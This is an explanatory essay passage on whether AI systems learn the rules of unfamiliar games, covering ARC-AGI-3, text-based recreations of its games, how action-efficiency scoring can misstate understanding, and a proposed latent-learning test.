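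### Systems that learn the rules of a new game

The agents in these experiments couldn't learn from their mistakes after training. A robot that kept learning would lose much less reward when the lamp failed. It would discover the fault the first time it took the corridor under a lit lamp and found the door shut. This happens on 15% of mornings, so the discovery would take about seven mornings on average. If the robot then switched to reading the door, it would lose about 1.5 in total, whereas a robot that never adapted would keep losing 0.23 every morning.

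Some AI systems in 2026 can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game as they play. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of visual games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the public games as short strings of text to reduce the role of perception and spatial reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without instructions. The text versions couldn't preserve all the spatial puzzles, so the result doesn't show that the model would do as well with pictures. But unless it had seen very similar games in training, it must have worked out these rules by playing.

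But scores on the original games don't measure how much of a game a system has understood. According to *VISTA* (2026), which tests Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, the score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number that first-time human players need. A level finished with too many actions earns partial credit, and an unfinished level earns none. A system could therefore understand most of the rules and still score low because it explored inefficiently or couldn't carry out its plan.

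High scores are ambiguous too. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview of the benchmark that ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, so it could finish levels by recording where each action led and trying whatever it hadn't tried yet. It would learn some of the game's transitions, but not necessarily a general rule that would still work in a new layout. The current scoring penalizes this strategy, but a system that scores well may still have learned only what it needed to win.

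To find out whether a system had learned more than its original goal required, researchers could adapt the latent learning test. They could add an object that moves in a regular pattern and never affects the outcome of the original game, then set a new goal that depends on that object. Researchers could not tell from a perfect score on the original game whether the system would pass this test.
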